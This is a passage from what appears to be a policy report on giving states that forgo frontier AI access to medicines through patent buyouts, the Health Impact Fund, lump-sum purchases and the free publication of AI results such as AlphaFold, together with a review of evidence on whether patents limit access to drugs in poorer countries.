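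Collusion is harder to prevent. Suppose the tablet's owner bribes three rivals to bid $700 million each. The government's offer then rises from $680 million to $1.4 billion. In one case in ten, a rival has to pay $700 million for a patent worth $350 million, so the rivals' expected loss is $35 million. The owner can cover that out of the extra $720 million from the government.

Kremer suggests several safeguards against bribery. If the price is based on the third-highest bid, the owner has to bribe three companies instead of one. The government could reward informers, ban the owner from buying the patent back, and sometimes force a bidder it suspects to buy the patent at its own bid. It could also cap the price at a multiple of the drug's actual sales. The cap looks the most dependable, because large drug companies already do business with one another and could hide a bribe in another deal.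 However, an owner might inflate sales before the buyout. *Market Outcomes and Dynamic Patent Buyouts* includes this problem in its model of payments based on sales.

A government could also offer a flat price and buy only from owners who accept it. *Valuing Pharmaceutical Drug Innovations* (2022) simulates such a scheme for drugs from small firms. Even where a drug's value to society was no higher than the median market value, an offer of about a fifth of that value was enough to buy some drugs. But owners keep drugs worth more than the offer, and those are likely to include the drugs a forgoing state most wants.

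Buyouts have two further limits in an AI agreement. First, they do not include know-how, and Kremer recommends them for drugs that many firms can easily make. Second, if a frontier state made an invention free to use worldwide, countries that had refused to sign would benefit too. The frontier state could instead buy only the patent in the forgoing state and any patent in the country where the product is made. It would also have to buy out any data exclusivity.

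### The Health Impact Fund

The economist Aidan Hollis and the philosopher Thomas Pogge proposed a fund that would pay for results instead of patents. CMAJ, the journal of the Canadian Medical Association, described an annual pool of $6 billion. A company could register any new medicine and agree to sell it at cost. In return, it would receive a share of the pool each year in proportion to how much the medicine had improved people's health. After ten annual payments, the medicine would become generic, according to the Global Solutions Initiative (2023).

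The fund would measure health in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poor health as a fraction of one. Suppose all the registered medicines produce 12 million QALYs in a year, so that the fund pays $500 for each. If 2 million people worldwide take the kidney tablet and each gains 0.05 of a QALY, the tablet produces 100,000 QALYs and earns its company $50 million.

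This would not tempt a company with many rich customers. A company that charges $3,000 a year for tablets that cost $150 to make earns $50 million a year from about 17,500 patients. But a vaccine for a disease of the poor might have almost no paying customers, so nobody would want to develop it. If it produced a million QALYs, the fund would make it worth $500 million a year.

The pool is fixed, so the payment per QALY adjusts. If companies registered fewer medicines and the total fell to 3 million, the fund would pay $2,000 per QALY, and the tablet would earn $200 million. The higher rate would attract more medicines until it fell again.

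The main practical objection is that health gains are hard to measure. The fund has to compare patients' health with what it would have been without the medicine, often in countries with poor medical records. Sales figures do not show whether patients took the tablets, and the makers of two drugs used together may each claim credit for the same improvement. Supporters can reply that health systems such as Britain's already use QALYs to decide which drugs to buy. Companies would also have reason to challenge one another's figures, since an exaggerated claim reduces everyone else's share. The estimates would still be rough, but ordinary drug prices are a poor measure of health gain too, because they depend so much on what patients can pay.

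Payment for results also gives a company more reason than a licence does to train doctors and help provide diagnostic tests, because the company earns money only when patients get better. The Health Impact Fund (2021), the organization that promotes the idea, has proposed a pilot that would require companies to support such work where patients need it.

Funding is a bigger obstacle. Companies will not plan ten years of research around a pool that a parliament can cancel in its next budget, and each government would prefer others to pay. FES, a German political foundation, describes a fund that both rich and poor countries would pay into, whereas advance market commitments depend mostly on rich donors. Supporters argue that governments would recover part of the cost through cheaper medicines. Governments have not yet been persuaded. More than fifteen years after the proposal, the Health Impact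 Fund still describes a five-year pilot as an important first step.

*New global pools impact funds* proposes similar funds that would pay for crops according to harvests and for green technology according to the emissions it prevents. Harvests are easier to measure than health, but a crop fund would need to separate the effect of the seed from that of the weather.

### Prizes and lump-sum purchases

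A prize pays a fixed sum to whoever meets a stated goal. Britain offered £20,000 in 1714 for a way to find longitude at sea, and the clockmaker John Harrison later spent years arguing with the judges over whether he had earned it. In the 1990s the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a cheap test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia, but nobody won. Kremer criticizes such prizes for not allowing trade-offs, because a test that narrowly misses one requirement gets nothing, even if it is excellent in every other way.

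Prize funds are meant to avoid this by judging inventions after they appear. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced bills in the US Congress that would have let generic firms copy new medicines immediately and rewarded the inventors from a fund, but none passed. The 2011 version set the fund at 0.55 per cent of US GDP, more than $80 billion a year. Unlike the Health Impact Fund, which companies could choose not to join, Sanders's fund would have replaced exclusive rights to sell medicines altogether.

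Australia used a simpler method for hepatitis C. New drugs could cure the disease in about twelve weeks, but they usually cost tens of thousands of dollars per patient, so the government could treat only a fraction of patients. In 2015 it agreed to spend about A$1 billion over five years, and the companies agreed to supply the drugs for everyone who needed treatment. Suerie Moon and Elise Erickson estimated in 2019 that Australia would treat about 104,000 people under the deal, at less than A$10,000 each.

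Once the government had agreed to the lump sum, treating another patient added almost nothing to its drug bill, so it had good reason to find and treat as many people as possible. The companies kept their patents and gave up little, because Australia would never have bought so many courses at full price. But the contracts are confidential, and the deal suited a curable disease. A chronic disease would require a new agreement every few years.

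The middle-income state in the kidney tablet example spends $60 million a year to treat 20,000 of its 100,000 patients. The company could supply the other 80,000 for another $12 million in production costs and keep the same profit, so a fair lump sum would be $72 million. A generic licence would cost the same in total, with the state paying $15.75 million for tablets and the royalty, and the frontier state paying about $56.25 million in compensation.

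The lump sum needs no transfer of know-how, no waiver of data exclusivity and no new factory, so patients could get the tablet almost immediately. But the state would still depend on one company and would learn nothing about making medicines. It might sensibly accept a lump-sum arrangement for the first few years while a local manufacturer prepared to take over.

### Which schemes a forgoing state could join

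Least-developed countries would gain most from advance market commitments and a Health Impact Fund, because both give companies a reason to develop products for people who cannot pay. The frontier state would have to provide nearly all the money. A commitment could also cover middle-income states, but Kremer and colleagues warn that companies might then demand higher prices to make up for lost sales.

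States with factories could take part as suppliers, as the Serum Institute did. Gavi's African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator already pays manufacturers to do this. It offers each one $10 million for filling vials with a priority vaccine, and then $0.30 a dose. A factory filling 20 million doses a year would earn another $6 million annually, subject to the scheme's caps.

Middle-income states would do better with lump-sum purchases or buyouts of their national patents. The frontier state could compensate the company for its lost profit, and the forgoing state could pay the cost of making the tablets. Rich forgoing states can already afford either scheme, and Australia made its lump-sum deal without an AI treaty. A frontier state would therefore have to offer such states a substantial subsidy, which would be expensive because their drug prices are high.

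A Health Impact Fund could include all three groups, but it would be a weak reward for signing if every country got the medicines at cost. The frontier states could let companies charge ordinary prices in rich countries that had not signed, while still selling at cost in poor ones. That would give Japan or Britain a reason to join without withholding medicines from patients in Malawi. The fund's full $6 billion a year is about 0.02 per cent of American GDP, so the United States could pay for it alone if it valued the agreement enough.

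### Whether AI makes inventions cheaper to buy

AI should lower the payment that companies need to develop a new drug, but perhaps not by much. Suppose each candidate costs $20 million to discover and an average of $100 million to test in people, and one in ten succeeds. A company must then spend $1.2 billion for each approved drug. An advance commitment has to offer at least that much profit, plus compensation for the years of delay. If AI cuts the cost of discovery by 90 per cent, the total falls to $1.02 billion, a saving of 15 per cent. If AI instead doubles the success rate, the total falls to $600 million.

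Better odds of success in trials therefore matter much more than cheaper discovery, but the few AI-discovered drugs in trials so far have not shown how much AI improves those odds. A frontier state that set a price now for drugs of the 2030s could overpay badly if the odds improved. It could reduce this risk by making shorter commitments or asking companies to bid for the contract.

The price of an existing patent depends on what its owner can earn, not on what the research cost. If AI found the kidney tablet for a tenth of the usual cost, the owner would still want $350 million for the patent in one country. But if AI helped three other companies design equally good tablets, competition would keep any of them from charging $3,000 for long, and each patent would be worth far less.

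The Health Impact Fund's payment rate would adjust without any new negotiation. If AI doubled the health gain from registered medicines to 24 million QALYs a year, the fund would pay $250 per QALY instead of $500, and the total bill would stay at $6 billion.

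## AlphaFold and free publication of AI results

France paid to open Daguerre's process to everyone, but a developer can also publish a discovery without being paid. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses similar AI to design drugs, publishes far less.

### The protein database

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket in a protein, so chemists want to know the protein's shape. Finding it by experiment often took a year or more. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids, in many cases almost as accurately as an experiment. In 2021, DeepMind released the code and opened a free database of predictions with the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI). Version 6 of the database contains 241,070,489 structures,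 according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database release notes*.

AlphaFold DB offers its data under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use as long as users give credit. A drug company can download a structure, design a molecule to fit it and patent the molecule without paying DeepMind.

By November 2025 more than 3 million researchers had used the database, including over 1 million in low- and middle-income countries, according to Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaFold*. Those countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people but only about a third of the database's users. They include China, India and Brazil, so the total does not show how many users work in the poorest countries.

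*Towards globally equitable bioinformatics adoption* (Magaña, Gopalasingam and colleagues, 2026), co-written by EMBL-EBI and DeepMind staff, concludes that free access has not led to equal use. Researchers in many poorer countries have unreliable electricity, slow internet and too little computing power. One-off workshops rarely build lasting expertise.

Training can also help scientists leave their home countries. *Leveraging AlphaFold for innovation and sustainable health research in Africa* (Nji, Cramer and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop that chose 20 participants from more than 100 applicants. Most wanted to move to richer countries for long periods because they lacked laboratories and funding at home, and half had already taken steps to do so. The organizers trained 100 people in 2025 and hope to reach 1,000 within a decade, according to *AlphaFold can help African researchers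 to do cutting-edge structural biology* (Nji, 2026).

More hopefully, *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) reports that universities ranked roughly 137th to 500th raised their share of structural biology papers in 17 leading journals from about 24 per cent to 30 per cent by 2023. But free access to AlphaFold's database cannot explain most of this rise, which came in the two years after AlphaFold's first version won a competition in 2018, before the database existed. The study also leaves out universities ranked below 500th.

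### Research on neglected diseases

Free protein structures help most where scientists had few before. About 10.5 million people live with Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Latin America, and the only two drugs for it date from the 1970s. Experiments have revealed the structures of 273 of the parasite's proteins, whereas AlphaFold's database has about 19,000 predictions. Ros-Lucas, Martínez-Peinado and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Molecular Similarity and AlphaFold-Based Structural Alignment for Target Discovery*, used these predictions to work out which proteins a drug acts on. Their method found the right target for six of eight compounds with known targets.

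Other researchers have built on the database. *BENDER DB* maps possible drug-binding sites on 101,813 predicted structures from organisms that cause neglected diseases. But *Addressing infectious diseases in Africa by accelerating drug discovery through data science* warns that some predicted structures may be too inaccurate for software that tests how well a drug fits its target.

Hassabis and colleagues put the disease-related share of AlphaFold research at over 30 per cent. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, put it at 9.4 per cent for papers that cited AlphaFold directly and 14.8 per cent for those linked to it through other papers, compared with about 24 per cent for structural biology in general. The two estimates probably use different definitions of disease research. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also found that papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as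 likely to be cited in clinical articles as other structural biology papers. They caution that this may be because stronger research teams adopted AlphaFold sooner.

AlphaFold seems to have drawn scientists towards less familiar proteins. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, examined 245,396 protein structures determined by experiment. The share from new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but stopped falling after AlphaFold 2's release.

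### AlphaFold 3 and Isomorphic Labs

DeepMind was less generous with AlphaFold 3, which it developed with Isomorphic and announced in May 2024. This version also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. At first, scientists could use it only through a website that did not let them test potential drugs, according to Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*. DeepMind said this balanced researchers' access against commercial interests. After scientists complained that they could not check the results, DeepMind released the code that November for non-commercial use. Researchers still have to ask DeepMind for the model's weights.

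Rivals soon built open versions of AlphaFold 3. Within days of the code's release, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced a model that it said matched AlphaFold 3's accuracy, and let companies use it for free (MIT Jameel Clinic's *Introducing Boltz-1*). In October 2025, a consortium led from Columbia University released OpenFold3, a reconstruction of AlphaFold 3 that companies can also use, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. *AlphaFold3-family model weights, converted to run in one package* lists seven such models, including one from the Chinese company ByteDance. If a frontier state had offered AlphaFold 3 as a reward in May 2024, the offer would have lost much of its value within about six months.

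Isomorphic has kept its newest system proprietary. Scientific American reported that the company described its drug-design engine in February 2026 in a 27-page document that gave little idea of how to reproduce it. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced that it had raised another $5 billion. That brought its total to more than $7.7 billion, although none of its drugs had yet entered clinical trials, according to pharmaphorum's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in massive third round* (2026).

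These investors presumably expect exclusive rights to the drugs. DeepMind could give away protein structures because they are a starting point for research, and Isomorphic can profit from them even if everyone else has them. Isomorphic would lose far more by publishing a finished drug molecule before applying for a patent.

Isomorphic's investors include Britain's Sovereign AI Fund and Temasek, which Singapore's government owns. If either country gave up frontier AI, it could still share in the company's profits. But shareholders gain from high drug prices, so Britain would have to weigh the return on its investment against cheaper medicines for its health service.

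### What publication does in law

Patent examiners compare each application with the prior art, meaning everything that was already public. They must refuse a patent on something that a paper, website or database anywhere in the world has already disclosed. In Europe this generally applies even if the inventors published the work themselves before filing. American law gives inventors a year after their own disclosure to apply.

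Companies sometimes publish a discovery so that nobody else can patent it, a tactic called defensive publication. In 1994 the drug company Merck agreed to pay Washington University in St. Louis to identify human gene sequences and put them in a public database. Merck wanted to use the sequences in its research without licensing them from rivals.

To block a later patent on a molecule, a publication must give a skilled chemist enough information to make it, but does not have to prove that the drug works. An AI system could generate a billion structures overnight, but publishing the list alone might not stop a company from patenting a molecule that chemists did not know how to make. A frontier state that wanted to keep its discoveries free of patents should therefore publish how to make each molecule along with its structure.

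If it does this for the kidney tablet, nobody can then patent the molecule. A company could still patent a new salt that keeps better in hot weather, a once-weekly version, a cheaper way of making the drug, or its use against another disease, provided the improvement is itself new and inventive. Other firms could still sell the original version, unless it proved so unstable that only the patented salt was practical.

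The publisher can reduce this risk by describing likely variants as well. Countries can also refuse weak patents on improvements. India does not allow patents on new uses of known drugs, and allows them on new forms only if the new form works better.

AlphaFold's predictions are even less of a barrier to patents, because publishing a protein's shape does not disclose a drug that fits it. The COVID Moonshot, an open project that began in 2020, shows how a company can develop a patented drug from free data. Its scientists published thousands of designs for antiviral molecules and images of molecules bound to a protein of the virus. The Japanese company Shionogi drew partly on this data to develop ensitrelvir, which Japan approved in 2022. Shionogi owns the drug and licensed generic production for poorer countries through the Medicines Patent Pool.

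Publication also does not cancel earlier patents. A company may have filed an application before it published, or someone else's broad patent may already cover the molecule. Applications normally stay secret for 18 months, so a search on the day of publication could miss one. An agreement should require the publisher to give up its own patents and to pay for a second search later.

### From a published molecule to a medicine

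Someone still has to test the molecule in people. A company that paid for trials of the kidney tablet would face rivals selling the same tablet for $150 a year. At that price, with production costs of $120, it would make $30 per patient per year. If the trials cost $300 million, it would have to supply ten million patients for a year to recover its money.

Data exclusivity could solve this problem in rich countries. With 100,000 American patients paying $3,000 each, the company would earn $288 million a year and recover the cost of the trials in little more than a year, out of five years of exclusivity. A published molecule might therefore still reach the market, but at first only in countries with exclusivity and at a monopoly price.

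This would not work for Chagas disease, because most patients are too poor to pay such prices. Most drug candidates also fail. Ros-Lucas and colleagues describe how the antifungal posaconazole looked promising against the Chagas parasite in early research but did worse in patients than one of the old drugs. A funder would have to pay for the failures as well as the successes.

Governments and charities have paid for large trials before. In 1954 an American charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, funded a trial of Jonas Salk's polio vaccine involving about 1.8 million children. Nobody patented the vaccine, partly because the foundation's lawyers expected an application to fail because of earlier research. In 2020 Britain's publicly funded RECOVERY trial found that dexamethasone, a cheap generic steroid, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. That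 trial could start quickly because doctors had used dexamethasone for decades, whereas a new molecule would first need animal tests and small safety trials.

Non-profit developers can take a molecule through all these stages. DNDi, which works on neglected diseases, found fexinidazole among compounds that the German company Hoechst had abandoned in the 1980s. It developed the drug with Sanofi, and in 2018 European regulators endorsed it as the first sleeping sickness treatment taken entirely as pills. DNDi reports that it has delivered thirteen treatments and has used AlphaFold in its research on two parasitic infections, Chagas disease and leishmaniasis.

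DNDi has estimated that it can develop a new drug for €60 million to €190 million, including the cost of failures. At that price, €1 billion a year would pay for roughly five to sixteen new drugs. Drugs for chronic diseases would cost more, because their trials often need thousands of patients and take several years. DNDi also relies on donors and on companies that contribute compounds, staff or factories, so it could not quickly take on hundreds of molecules from AI systems.

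Prizes or a Health Impact Fund could repay companies for trials instead. Whoever pays should require the company that registers the drug to waive data exclusivity.

### Results that may be unsafe to publish

Some biological discoveries could help people cause harm as well as treat disease. For example, research on how a virus spreads may help scientists prepare for an outbreak but may also help someone start one. A publisher that misjudges the danger cannot recall a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

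Experts also disagree about which results are too dangerous to publish. In December 2011 an American advisory board recommended that two papers on bird flu leave out important details. The following March it supported publishing revised versions of both, though one by a vote of only 12 to 6.

Licensing allows more control than free publication because a frontier state could give a forgoing state a finished vaccine, or teach an inspected factory to make it, without publishing the research behind it. An ordinary patent would not keep that research secret, but American law lets the government block a patent and order the inventor not to disclose the invention when publication would threaten national security.

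A company could exaggerate the danger of sharing a discovery to protect its profits, so an independent panel should decide what to withhold. A forgoing state that loses access to a result because of the panel's decision should be able to choose another product. Most medicines would not raise the problem, since the formula for a kidney tablet, for example, would be of little use to someone planning an attack.

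### Publishing or licensing as a reward

Publication gives a state that forgoes frontier AI more security than a licence does. A new government in the frontier state could not withdraw access to a published molecule, and no company could leave Brazil off a list of licensed countries. No one would need to track tablets across borders, as Gilead does with lenacapavir.

But free publication gives states no reason to join the agreement. A middle-income state could save the $285 million a year on the kidney tablet without signing. The frontier state also loses a way to enforce the agreement. If one state resumed work on frontier AI, the frontier state could stop publishing new discoveries, but that would also punish every state that had kept its promise.

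It could instead promise to publish only if enough states joined. Suppose it offered to release all its AI-designed medicines once twenty of thirty named states had signed. The twentieth would have a strong reason to sign, but each of the others might wait, hoping that twenty would join without it. Requiring all thirty would remove that reason to wait, but would let any state hold out for extra benefits.

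A frontier state could also publish the molecule and reserve other help for states that sign. This would be a weak inducement to sign if the medicine were a simple tablet but a much stronger one if it were a vaccine, because signatories would get the know-how that a published formula leaves out.

The frontier state could also give signatories the results two years before publishing them. For the kidney tablet, this lead would be worth up to $570 million to the same middle-income state, if its factory was ready to start and its regulator had the trial data. But patients elsewhere would have to wait, and the frontier state would need to file for patents before sharing anything, because a recipient could publish the formula.

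## How far patents explain poor access: the evidence across countries

Publishing a molecule without patenting it removes the patent barrier, but patients may still never get the drug. The value of a patent licence to patients therefore depends on how many more people would get the product if it had no patents, and how much sooner they would get it.

### Counting patents on essential medicines

The debate began over how many medicines companies had patented in poor countries. In 2004 the lawyer Amir Attaran checked 319 products on the World Health Organization's Model List of Essential Medicines in 65 low- and middle-income countries. Only 17 were new enough to patent, and companies had not patented even those in most countries. Patents or applications covered 1.4 per cent of the 20,735 combinations of product and country. Attaran concluded that poverty was a much bigger obstacle to access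 than patents.

Critics objected that the list left out the drugs in dispute. Until 2002 the WHO's experts treated a high price as a reason to exclude a drug, so costly patented drugs were rarely listed. Among the 17 products that companies could have patented, the patenting rate was about a quarter, and most of the patents were in larger markets, where more patients live. The count is also out of date, because a country with no patent of its own can no longer rely on buying Indian copies.

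The same argument had begun in 2001, when Attaran and Lee Gillespie-White looked at 15 HIV drugs in 53 African countries and found patents in about a fifth of the possible drug-country combinations. Treatment Action Group's *Nongovernmental Organization Access Effort Dealt Stealth Blow By Ivy League Development Institute* reports that Oxfam, MSF and other groups responded by accepting that there were many barriers but insisting that patents did block affordable medicines that were easier to take. The two positions are compatible. South Africa, which had more people with HIV than almost any other country, had patents on 13 of the 15 drugs, and a patent on one ingredient can keep a three-drug pill off the market.

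### Prices in India before and after patents

In *Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals*, Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia estimated what patents would cost India before it introduced them. They used monthly prices and sales from 1999 and 2000 for the fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics that includes ciprofloxacin. Several of these drugs were still under patent in the United States, but in India local firms sold copies alongside the foreign brands. The economists measured how readily buyers switched between products when prices changed, then simulated the market without the local copies.

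Without price regulation, the foreign brands would have cost 100 to 400 per cent more. Even with prices frozen, India would have lost about $305 million a year, equal to half its spending on all antibiotics of this type. Most of that loss would have fallen on patients, probably because fewer pharmacies stocked the foreign brands. The loss might have shrunk over time if foreign companies had improved their distribution or licensed Indian firms. The foreign companies' profits would have risen by only about $20 million a year, which supports the idea that a licence can cost the giver far less than it is worth to the recipient. However, the estimates for losing all the local copies at once are very imprecise.

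The simulation also suggests that a licence to one drug in a family is worth most when patents cover all its close rivals. If local copies of norfloxacin, one of the four drugs, had disappeared alone, buyers would have lost only about $2 million a year, because they could have switched to copies of the other three. If copies of all four had disappeared, bringing back norfloxacin alone would have been worth about $160 million a year.

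India began granting product patents on medicines in 2005, and large price rises did not follow. In *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries*, Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal (2016) used differences in when patents were granted to estimate their effects on about 1,000 drugs between 2003 and 2011. A patent raised a drug's average price by about 3 per cent. The increase was about 6 per cent for drugs that the United States had approved between 1996 and 2004, and nearly 20 per cent for those that only one firm was selling when the reform began. Sales volumes hardly changed.

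The main reason is probably that these patents excluded almost nobody. Indian law let firms that were already selling a drug continue if they paid a reasonable royalty. Drugs that received patents had an average of 14.6 sellers in early 2006 and 14.7 five years later. The threat of price controls or compulsory licences may also have restrained the patent owners.

The study therefore provides little evidence about drugs that reach India under patent and never have a local copy. The drugs with a single seller are closer to this case, but a rise of 20 per cent still understates how much such a patent raises prices. It compares one seller's price before and after the patent, rather than comparing the patented price with the much lower one that several competing firms would have charged. In the United States, average prices often fall by 70 per cent or more after a patent expires.

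### Patents and the speed of launches

Patents can also help patients if they lead a company to sell a drug in a country it would otherwise ignore. Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, in *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs*, tracked 642 drugs in 76 countries from 1983 to 2002. Ten years after its first launch, a drug was on sale in an average of only 41 per cent of the countries. The cholesterol drug lovastatin reached Egypt twelve years after the United States. A quarter of new drugs reached the average high-income country within two years, but in low-income countries this took nine.

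Long patents on the drugs themselves shortened the wait by about 55 per cent in the main estimate, and by between just over 25 and 69 per cent in other versions of the analysis. Strict price controls lengthened it by about 25 per cent in the main estimate and by more than 80 per cent in another. Patents probably shorten the wait because the first seller has to register the drug, set up distribution and inform doctors, and rivals who can copy the product immediately benefit from this work without paying for it.

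Countries that choose strong patents may differ in other ways that attract drug companies. Cockburn and colleagues tried to correct for this by using features of each country's political system that should affect its patent law but not drug launches directly. This makes the result more credible, though it is hard to rule out that politics affects launches in ways other than through patent law. The study also records only when a drug first went on sale, so it treats a launch at a price few people could pay the same as one that reached everybody.

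The finding still matters for an AI agreement, because a drug could arrive later than it would have under a monopoly if a forgoing state gets the right to copy it but no firm has a reason to register it. The frontier state could pay the registration costs, or guarantee a first order to the manufacturer that registers the drug. Cockburn and colleagues suggest that countries recognize one another's trials and approvals, which would make launches cheaper for every firm.

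### What happened when the Pool lifted patents

The Medicines Patent Pool offers a more direct test, because its licences remove the patent barrier in some countries and not in others. Galasso and Schankerman (2020), in *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, followed 173 products for HIV, hepatitis C and tuberculosis in 129 countries from 2005 to 2018. When the Pool's licence covered a product in a country, the chance that at least one generic firm had permission to sell it there was 84 per cent, compared with 11 per cent without the licence. The chance that a generic firm launched it was only 10 per cent with the licence, compared with 7 per cent without.

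About 62 per cent of products licensed outside the Pool reached the market, compared with 12 per cent of those licensed inside it. Much of this gap comes from the way the Pool groups countries together. A firm that wants to sell in Vietnam gets permission for many other countries too, but launches only where it expects a profit. The original companies also became less active in countries that the Pool covered. During the first four years, the chance that any firm was selling the product there fell by about five percentage points. After that, however, the amount sold was about 60 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been.

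To test whether the Pool had simply chosen drugs that generic firms already wanted, Galasso and Schankerman compared its products with others it had tried and failed to license. The results for licensing were similar. Their sales data cover only 32 countries, mostly outside sub-Saharan Africa, where donors buy large quantities of generic HIV drugs, so the Pool's full effect on patients is probably larger than these data show. The published version of the study, *Licensing life-saving drugs for developing countries* (Galasso and Schankerman, 2024), still finds much smaller effects on launches and sales than on licensing.

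They also measured how sharply income affects a country's chance of inclusion. Among countries within $500 of the World Bank's threshold for upper-middle income, the Pool's licences covered 56 per cent of cases just below the line and 18 per cent just above it. The two groups had similar populations, HIV rates and health spending.

Wang (2019), in *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool*, used records of public drug purchases and found a substantial increase in generic supply. Wang's article in The Conversation reports a 7 per cent rise in the generic share, with larger gains where patents were in force. But the generic share can rise because the same patients switch to a cheaper product, which saves money without treating more people.

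Even a successful licence takes time to work. The Pool presents the HIV drug dolutegravir as one of its faster successes. The drug entered the Pool in April 2014, and the generic firms Cipla and Mylan signed up within three months. But they did not apply for the WHO's quality approval until November 2016, and shipped nothing to developing countries before spring 2017.

### Why the studies disagree

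The studies covered different drugs in markets with different numbers of sellers. Attaran counted mostly old medicines, for which a licence would change nothing. Chaudhuri and colleagues assumed that patents would remove every local copy from the market, while Duggan and colleagues studied patents that left most copies on sale. In a market with many existing sellers, or a good unpatented substitute, a patent usually has little effect on price.

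The effect of patents on access also depends on market size. If patents disappeared, a large middle-income country would attract several generic firms and prices would fall quickly, but a small poor country might attract none. Cockburn and colleagues describe a study of 59 countries by Margaret Kyle and Yi Qian, who found that patented drugs were only modestly more expensive and that the difference was smaller in poorer countries. Among launched drugs, patented ones also sold more, possibly because companies promote a drug more when nobody else can sell it.

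### Barriers that remain without a patent

The main Indian patent on semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, expired in March 2026. The patent had clearly been keeping competitors out, since generics accounted for about 74 per cent of monthly units by October, according to Business Standard's *Semaglutide mkt settles into steady growth six months after patent expiry* (2026). Business Standard's *Indian drugmakers take generic semaglutide battle to overseas markets* (2026) reports that Indian firms then began to compete abroad, including in Latin America and Africa.

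Demand was weaker than the companies had hoped. India has one of the world's largest populations living with obesity, but Business Today's *Waistlines expand but drug stocks pile up* (2026) reported in June that unsold stock was building up in the supply chain. Business Today's *Why is India’s obesity drug market thinning despite the GLP 1 rush?* (2026) said the harder task was now to find new patients and keep them on treatment. In August the drugmaker Lupin said the market was smaller than it had first expected, according to Business Today's *GLP 1 market may be smaller than expected, says Lupin* (2026).

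After HIV drug prices fell, the obstacle was money. Cipla offered treatment for $350 a year in 2001, but at the end of 2003 only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were receiving HIV drugs. By the end of 2009 about 3.9 million were, largely because the Global Fund and PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, had started paying. PEPFAR began with $15 billion over five years, which could have bought drugs for only 300,000 people at a time at the old price of $10,000 a year. Patients therefore needed both cheap generics and donors.

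That money is now less secure. The Daily Star notes that the Medicines Patent Pool and the Global Fund can deal with patents and procurement, but that other institutions have to get medicines to patients. One of them was the US aid agency USAID. In February 2025, the Trump administration decided to cancel most of USAID's foreign aid contracts.

How governments buy drugs also affects prices. Wang and Zahur (2025), in *Procurement Institutions and Essential Drug Supply in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, studied purchases by 106 countries from 2007 to 2017 and found that buying jointly lowered prices. Small buyers gained most from joining with other countries. Joint buying worked better for older drugs, while patent pools concentrate on newer ones, so a state that forgoes frontier AI could use both.

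Clinics often lack cheap medicines too. Public facilities in low- and middle-income countries stock essential medicines only 8 to 41 per cent of the time on average, although most of these medicines are long out of patent. *Access to Essential Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (2026), a review of 36 studies, identifies shortages in public clinics and high prices in private pharmacies as the main barriers.

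Patients also need a diagnosis. The hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir had no patent in Egypt, so local firms sold cheap copies from 2015. Within a few years the health ministry was running short of diagnosed patients to treat. It screened nearly 50 million adults in 2018 and 2019 and found about 2.2 million with antibodies to the virus. For some drugs, diagnosis requires a specialist laboratory. The leukaemia drug nilotinib, which the Pool has licensed, works only in patients with a particular genetic change, so a licence does little where nobody can test for that change.

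### A worked example with several barriers

The earlier calculations for the kidney tablet assumed that every patient was ready to start treatment and only needed someone to pay. Suppose instead that 100,000 people in each of three countries have the disease, and that each person must pass through several stages. The percentages are illustrative, and each applies to the people who got through the previous stage.

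| Stage | Rich state | Middle-income state | Least-developed country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a diagnosis | 80% | 70% | 10% |
| Sees someone who can prescribe the tablet | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| Can get it from a local clinic or pharmacy | 100% | 90% | 40% |
| Is willing to keep taking it | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| Can pay, or has a payer, at $3,000 a year | 95% | 20% | 5% |
| Can pay, or has a payer, at $150 a year | 100% | 100% | 60% |
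| **People treated at $3,000** | 57,760 | 7,560 | 60 |
| **People treated at $150** | 60,800 | 37,800 | 720 |

Removing the patent gets the tablet to about 30,000 more people in the middle-income state, because price was the main barrier there. In the rich state, only about 3,000 more people get it, but treating those already taking it costs about $165 million a year less. In the least-developed country, the number treated rises twelvefold, the largest percentage increase, but this is only 660 more people.

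The licence would help more patients in the least-developed country if it came with other help. Suppose a screening programme raised the share of people with a diagnosis from 10 to 50 per cent. Without the licence, at $3,000 a year, the number treated would rise from 60 to 300. Adding the licence would raise it to 3,600. Screening would make the licence five times as valuable, so a frontier state that wanted to help patients there should offer to pay for both.

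Multiplying the percentages is a simplification, because one barrier can affect another. A health ministry has more reason to screen people once it can afford to treat them, as in Egypt. But a company with exclusive rights may train doctors to recognize the disease, and stop when generics arrive.

Delays work differently because a country can tackle several barriers at once, and the slowest usually determines when patients get the drug. If the patent has ten years left and it takes seven years to set up screening and train staff, an immediate licence brings widespread treatment forward by three years. If the preparations take twelve years, the licence alone does not bring it forward, although the few patients already diagnosed would benefit sooner.

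### Which AI discoveries would benefit most from a licence

Small-molecule drugs such as rentosertib are the best candidates for licensing, because generic firms can usually copy them and competition can cut the price by 90 per cent or more. A licence would help most with a new drug that has no good unpatented alternative, in a middle-income country that can already diagnose the disease. If AI produces many similar drugs, the frontier state need not license all of them, because the antibiotic simulation suggests that a few well-chosen licences could provide much of the benefit.

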